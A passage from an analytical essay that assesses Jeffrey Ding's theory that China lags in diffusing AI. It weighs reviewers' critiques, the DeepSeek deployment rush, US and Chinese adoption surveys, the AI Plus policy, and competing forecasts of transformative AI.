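That answer is a good one about how to measure power, but it does not show that slow adoption of computers, rather than the lack of reform, held Japan back. Kang also used one of the book's own figures against it. Ding attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Kang takes this as a sign that China can keep catching up. Ding did not address the point in his response, but his 2024 essay contains a possible reply. Growth in China's total factor productivity fell from 2.8% in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. Productivity growth slowed in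 other countries too, so the fall is not clear evidence of a problem specific to China.

The fourth reviewer, the Harvard historian Victor Seow, asked who decides what counts as successful adoption. A government may report that a system is in place when people hardly use it or cannot maintain it. Ding agreed that the question was worth asking but addressed only the related question of how to identify general-purpose technologies. Seow's objection applies to Ding's evidence on China, since a firm that has a cloud account can look the same in a survey as one that has reorganised its work around the cloud.

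### What the theory leaves out

Ding told the senators that his claims are mainly about economic growth, not military power. He makes exceptions even within the economy. He told The Wire China that for a new drug, what matters may be which company develops it first.

He does not exclude military power entirely, though. In the testimony he noted that an armed force can be the first to field an advanced weapon and still be slow to adopt it throughout its units. He also told Schneider that he concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into military strength. That conversion takes time, so the theory is much more useful for judging where China may stand in twenty or thirty years than what its armed forces could do with a new AI system next year.

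### A change of mind?

Ding credits his reading for the shift. He told The Wire China that his ideas about China's weak diffusion "came mostly from Chinese language analysis", and that he would not have reached them from English sources alone. He told Schneider that one inspiration for the diffusion-deficit article was ChinAI translations about companies trying to use computer vision to inspect cutting tools and knives on production lines. These companies never made the news, unlike the AI start-ups that investors and journalists were following.

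Ding also developed his historical theory early. His 2021 doctoral thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*, already set the diffusion of general-purpose technologies against the leading-sector account. In his 2025 response to the *Asia Policy* reviewers, he said that he had been reading and writing about the topic for "the better part of seven years". He therefore started around the end of 2018, within a year or so of the index and probably before his June 2019 testimony. He was measuring capability and developing the theory at the same time, and the theory gradually became the main basis for his assessments of China, but not because measuring capability had failed.

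Ding's conclusion did not change. He told Schneider that in both of his appearances before the U.S.-China commission, in 2019 and 2023, his first recommendation was that the status quo is a defensible option. In the ChinaFile interview *U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess*, he said that the consensus "significantly overstates" China's capability in science and technology.

A sceptic could say that the switch to diffusion let Ding keep his earlier conclusion that China trailed the United States. China was almost level with the United States on the innovation indicators of the 2020 index, and only the diffusion indicators showed a wide gap. The dates are a partial defence, since Ding had developed the theory from British, American and Japanese history before he published the article on China. He also disputed some of the innovation rankings, arguing that conference papers,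 where the United States led, are a better guide to AI research than journal articles.

Ding acknowledged Chinese advances in innovation without changing his overall view. By November 2024 he was writing that some Chinese models had beaten their strongest Western competitors on certain tests, but that China still had an implementation gap. In an interview on 30 April 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Wang (2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*) asked him how capable China was of integrating AI into its economy and armed forces. Ding still saw a diffusion deficit and still cited the many Chinese companies that did not use cloud computing. He also said it was "too early to tell" how well China would adopt AI at scale.

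## Has China been as slow to adopt AI as Ding expected?

More than half of China's population now uses generative AI, so personal use has not spread slowly. Ding's expectation was about businesses, though. He was right that much of their early adoption was shallow, but current figures do not show that Chinese firms still trail American ones by a wide margin.

### The rush to install DeepSeek

Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, institutions across China were announcing that they used DeepSeek. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cited a count by Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" it by early March. Reaching that many governments in seven weeks is faster than would be expected of a technology that takes decades to spread. The city of Guiyang used DeepSeek in a chatbot, a residents'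 hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services. Beijing's government presented its new assistant for registering companies as an "AI civil servant". Three weeks after the release, the port of Ningbo Zhoushan reported that it was already using DeepSeek to track cargo and vehicles.

Ding replied that summer in ChinAI issue #321, *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. He explained that state-owned companies, local governments and the armed forces were mostly buying an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. He also translated a Leiphone article, *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), which reported that inquiries had fallen since April from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one leading vendor had received a repeat order, from a research institute for two machines. A state-owned company in Guangdong had issued a tender of nearly 30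 pages, with a budget of 400,000 yuan (about $56,000), that did not specify the type of chip.

Ding drew several explanations from the article. Installation took time because vendors had to test the machines on site and train the customers' staff. Vendors often announced that an application worked with their machine about a month before it did. Customers also struggled to combine the model with their own data. Hospital departments kept separate records, small hospitals had outdated computer systems, and in large hospitals a machine might not serve enough people at once. Buyers were also reluctant to pay for software, which Ding traced partly to the piracy of the 2000s. Even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10% to 20% of their machines.

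Many early buyers had not worried about any of this because, in Ding's words, they wanted to "check a box". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes similar motives. State-owned companies and local governments were leading the adoption of DeepSeek despite billions of dollars of debt, partly because provincial officials wanted to attract investment and look competent. The same kinds of buyers had rushed to procure AI after the national plan of 2017.

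But Ding's assessment of the machines rests on one trade article, whose main informants appear under pseudonyms, and the article is less negative than his summary. He left out Zhao's reports that some leading vendors had sold close to 10 billion yuan's worth of machines in half a year, and that some manufacturers were still selling at least 1,000 a month in May. Ding wrote that the machines had "not diffused past early adopters", yet Zhao described new orders from colleges, local companies and the governments of smaller cities, which had actual business needs and bought cheaper machines with smaller models. These orders were small, but they are consistent with the beginning of wider diffusion.

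Zhao also found a foreign trading firm, with hundreds of stores, that used its machine well. After the firm installed a customer-service system, one employee could manage four or five stores instead of one or two, and the firm expected to recover its costs the following year. But the dealer who told Zhao about it had sold 20 or 30 machines, and this was the only one a customer was really using. The dealer's experience is good evidence that announcements and sales overstate use, but we can learn little from it about firms that use a model through the cloud, since they never buy a machine.

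Hardware was another obstacle. *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"* (Bao, 2025), which Ding translated that spring, reported that nearly 20 Chinese chip companies had announced support for distilled versions of DeepSeek, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. Only a few could run the full model. With 671 billion parameters, it usually needs several servers working together, and Chinese chipmakers had not yet connected servers well enough. The leading chipmakers' systems produced about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with 16 or 32 chips, while comfortable reading requires about 20. An institution could therefore announce that it used "DeepSeek" while running a much weaker model. Bao's informants expected most of the chip companies to catch up within months, so the hardware problem explains a slow start better than a lasting deficit.

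### Who uses AI in each country?

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, has recorded very fast growth in personal use of generative AI. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that CNNIC counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from under 18% a year earlier. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the total had passed 700 million by June 2026.

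Microsoft's estimates put China much lower, at 15.4% of working-age adults compared with 26.3% in the United States, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft relies partly on data from Windows computers, and Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. The estimates also predate the growth of 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that China's dedicated AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, 85% more than a year before. That is over a third of the population, so Microsoft's figure is now too low. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American use at 31.3% for the first quarter, and China may well have caught up.

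Ding's theory depends on how people use AI at work, and most AI use in China is light. The app users averaged 183 minutes a month, about two minutes per session. In CNNIC's survey, 76% of users asked AI questions, while 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

Business use is harder to compare. The best Chinese figure is an official one that covers manufacturers above a certain size, published in People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms of every size whether they have used AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the overall results, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, breaks them down by firm size.

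| Businesses | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China, larger manufacturers | Over 30% | June 2026 |
| United States, all firms | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| United States, firms with 100–249 employees | 33.5% | October 2026 |
| United States, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |

At face value, China's larger manufacturers use AI at roughly the same rate as medium-sized American firms. But the American figures include finance, information and professional services, where use is highest, so China's manufacturers could be ahead of America's. On the other hand, the Chinese figure comes from a government that is promoting AI, and it may include older kinds of AI, such as cameras that inspect parts. It also leaves out small firms, where Ding expects adoption to be slowest.

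Results vary almost as much within the United States. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that 18% of firms but 41% of individuals used AI for work in late 2025. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for an AI product. Because results depend this much on the question and the sample, comparing separate national surveys cannot show which country is ahead.

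American adoption is also fairly shallow and narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census survey, found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A diffusion deficit is relative, so besides accounts of Chinese companies having trouble, Ding needs evidence that American companies have less.

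His main comparison is still cloud computing. ChinAI issue #360, published in May 2026, again put China's cloud adoption rate at half the American rate. Ding gave no date for the figure, which closely matches the 2018 data in his Senate testimony.

Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about adoption. They call industrial AI use China's "strongest lane", citing robotics, driverless taxis, and factories that use AI to inspect products, schedule work and detect faults. They attribute this to government purchasing and city trials that give companies access to roads, data and customers. Their examples are mostly from leading companies and cities, whereas Ding is interested in the typical firm. Both could be right, since a country can have the world's most automated factories and also many small workshops that barely use computers.

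Chinese models are also popular abroad, which is separate from adoption within China. By mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, developers had built over 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama. Researchers at Stanford's HAI institute think Chinese open-weight models are pulling ahead of American ones in this respect, but caution that nobody has complete data, because anyone can run such a model privately. In Ding's terms, this success adds to China's innovation capacity, but when Perplexity offers its American customers a model from Moonshot, the diffusion takes place in the United States.

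### Adoption as state policy

In August 2025 China's government made the diffusion of AI a national goal. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Before August, AI Plus had been closer to a slogan. In July, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme" that helped officials and companies mobilise resources.

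Parts of the plan seem to address the obstacles Ding had described. It promises shared test sites for applications, better datasets, computing power through the cloud, and rules that tolerate failed experiments. It also calls for AI education at every level and changes to the mix of university degrees, which could strengthen what Ding calls skill infrastructure. If he is right about how countries gain from a general-purpose technology, these measures matter more than the plan's targets.

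The targets are a poor guide to diffusion. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that the plan does not explain how to measure penetration. The smart devices it covers include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so consumers could bring the country close to 70% by replacing their phones, without any factory changing how it works. The targets may also encourage more of the box-ticking that Ding found in the DeepSeek rush, since local officials now have a number to report.

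Officials have published some encouraging figures since the AI Plus plan came out, including the 30% for manufacturers. CNNIC also found that 38.7% of internet users bought a smart device online in the first half of 2026. Neither figure measures progress toward the 70% target. Personal use was already growing very fast before the plan, so it is too soon to credit AI Plus with the increase.

### Weeks or decades?

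Whether China's adoption counts as slow also depends on how much time it has to adopt AI. Ding argued in ChinAI #360 that general-purpose technologies take decades to transform an economy, and said he had confirmed this for more than ten of them. Armed forces also took decades to electrify, and electricity changed them mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding mocked forecasts of imminent transformative AI by comparing the technology to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, but by May 2026 the company was writing about 2028.

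Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the paper Ding was attacking, argues that this technology will be different because AI increasingly helps to build AI. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and build better models, which then do more of the research, so a lead could compound. Anthropic expects systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and thinks a government that controls a model with a new military capability could deploy it in "weeks, not years". It wants tighter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so that the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months.

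Ding's accusation that the paper assumed China would win on adoption was not entirely fair. Anthropic treats adoption as a separate contest and warns of what could happen if China integrates slightly weaker models faster. In its unfavourable scenario, AI Plus succeeds. The scenario's weakness is that Anthropic cites China's policy priorities, and hardly any evidence of results, to argue that AI Plus might succeed.

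The two sides are also partly talking about different things. An army can field a new tool in one unit within weeks but take many years to reorganise around it. Ding drew this distinction in his Senate testimony. Anthropic's claim about weeks is therefore compatible with Ding's claim about decades, unless a few early uses are enough to shift the balance of power. Finding weaknesses in an enemy's software may be such a use, because a few specialists with the best model could do a lot of damage.

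A deeper objection to Ding is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories, invent appliances and train engineers. If AI can do much of the equivalent work, such as writing the software that connects a model to a hospital's records, the history of electricity is a weaker guide. Ding conceded that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development, but he pointed to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redefine their own jobs. Ding asked how long such changes would take to spread across a whole economy. The question is reasonable, but a team of three that reorganised itself and built a working product is weak evidence for a delay of decades.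 One reader commented under the issue that Ding had dismissed rapid self-improvement in little more than a sentence.

One group of forecasters has since brought its date forward, contrary to Ding's joke. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast covers AI research, not the use of AI in hospitals or factories.

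Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a stronger version of Ding's position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Deciding how a hospital should reorganise its work is open-ended, so adoption could stay slow even while models improve fast.

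The disagreement affects the case for export controls. Ding argues that the controls encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry. If AI has its main effects within two years, that industry would develop too late to matter much, but if the effects take ten years or more, the controls could leave the United States facing a stronger competitor.

Ding would have reason to doubt that China has a diffusion deficit if ordinary firms in its inland provinces used AI in as many parts of their business as similar American firms. His belief that AI will spread slowly can be tested separately, with the measure he described to Schneider of how long a technology takes to reach the median industry. If AI reaches that point in a few years and national productivity rises with it, AI will not have followed the slow pattern of electricity.

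The timelines of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project can be checked sooner, at the end of 2028. If AI can't do the work of leading researchers by then, those timelines were wrong. If it can, but companies and armies still need many years to make use of it, they were right about capability and Ding was right about diffusion. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of only 1.4% over three years.
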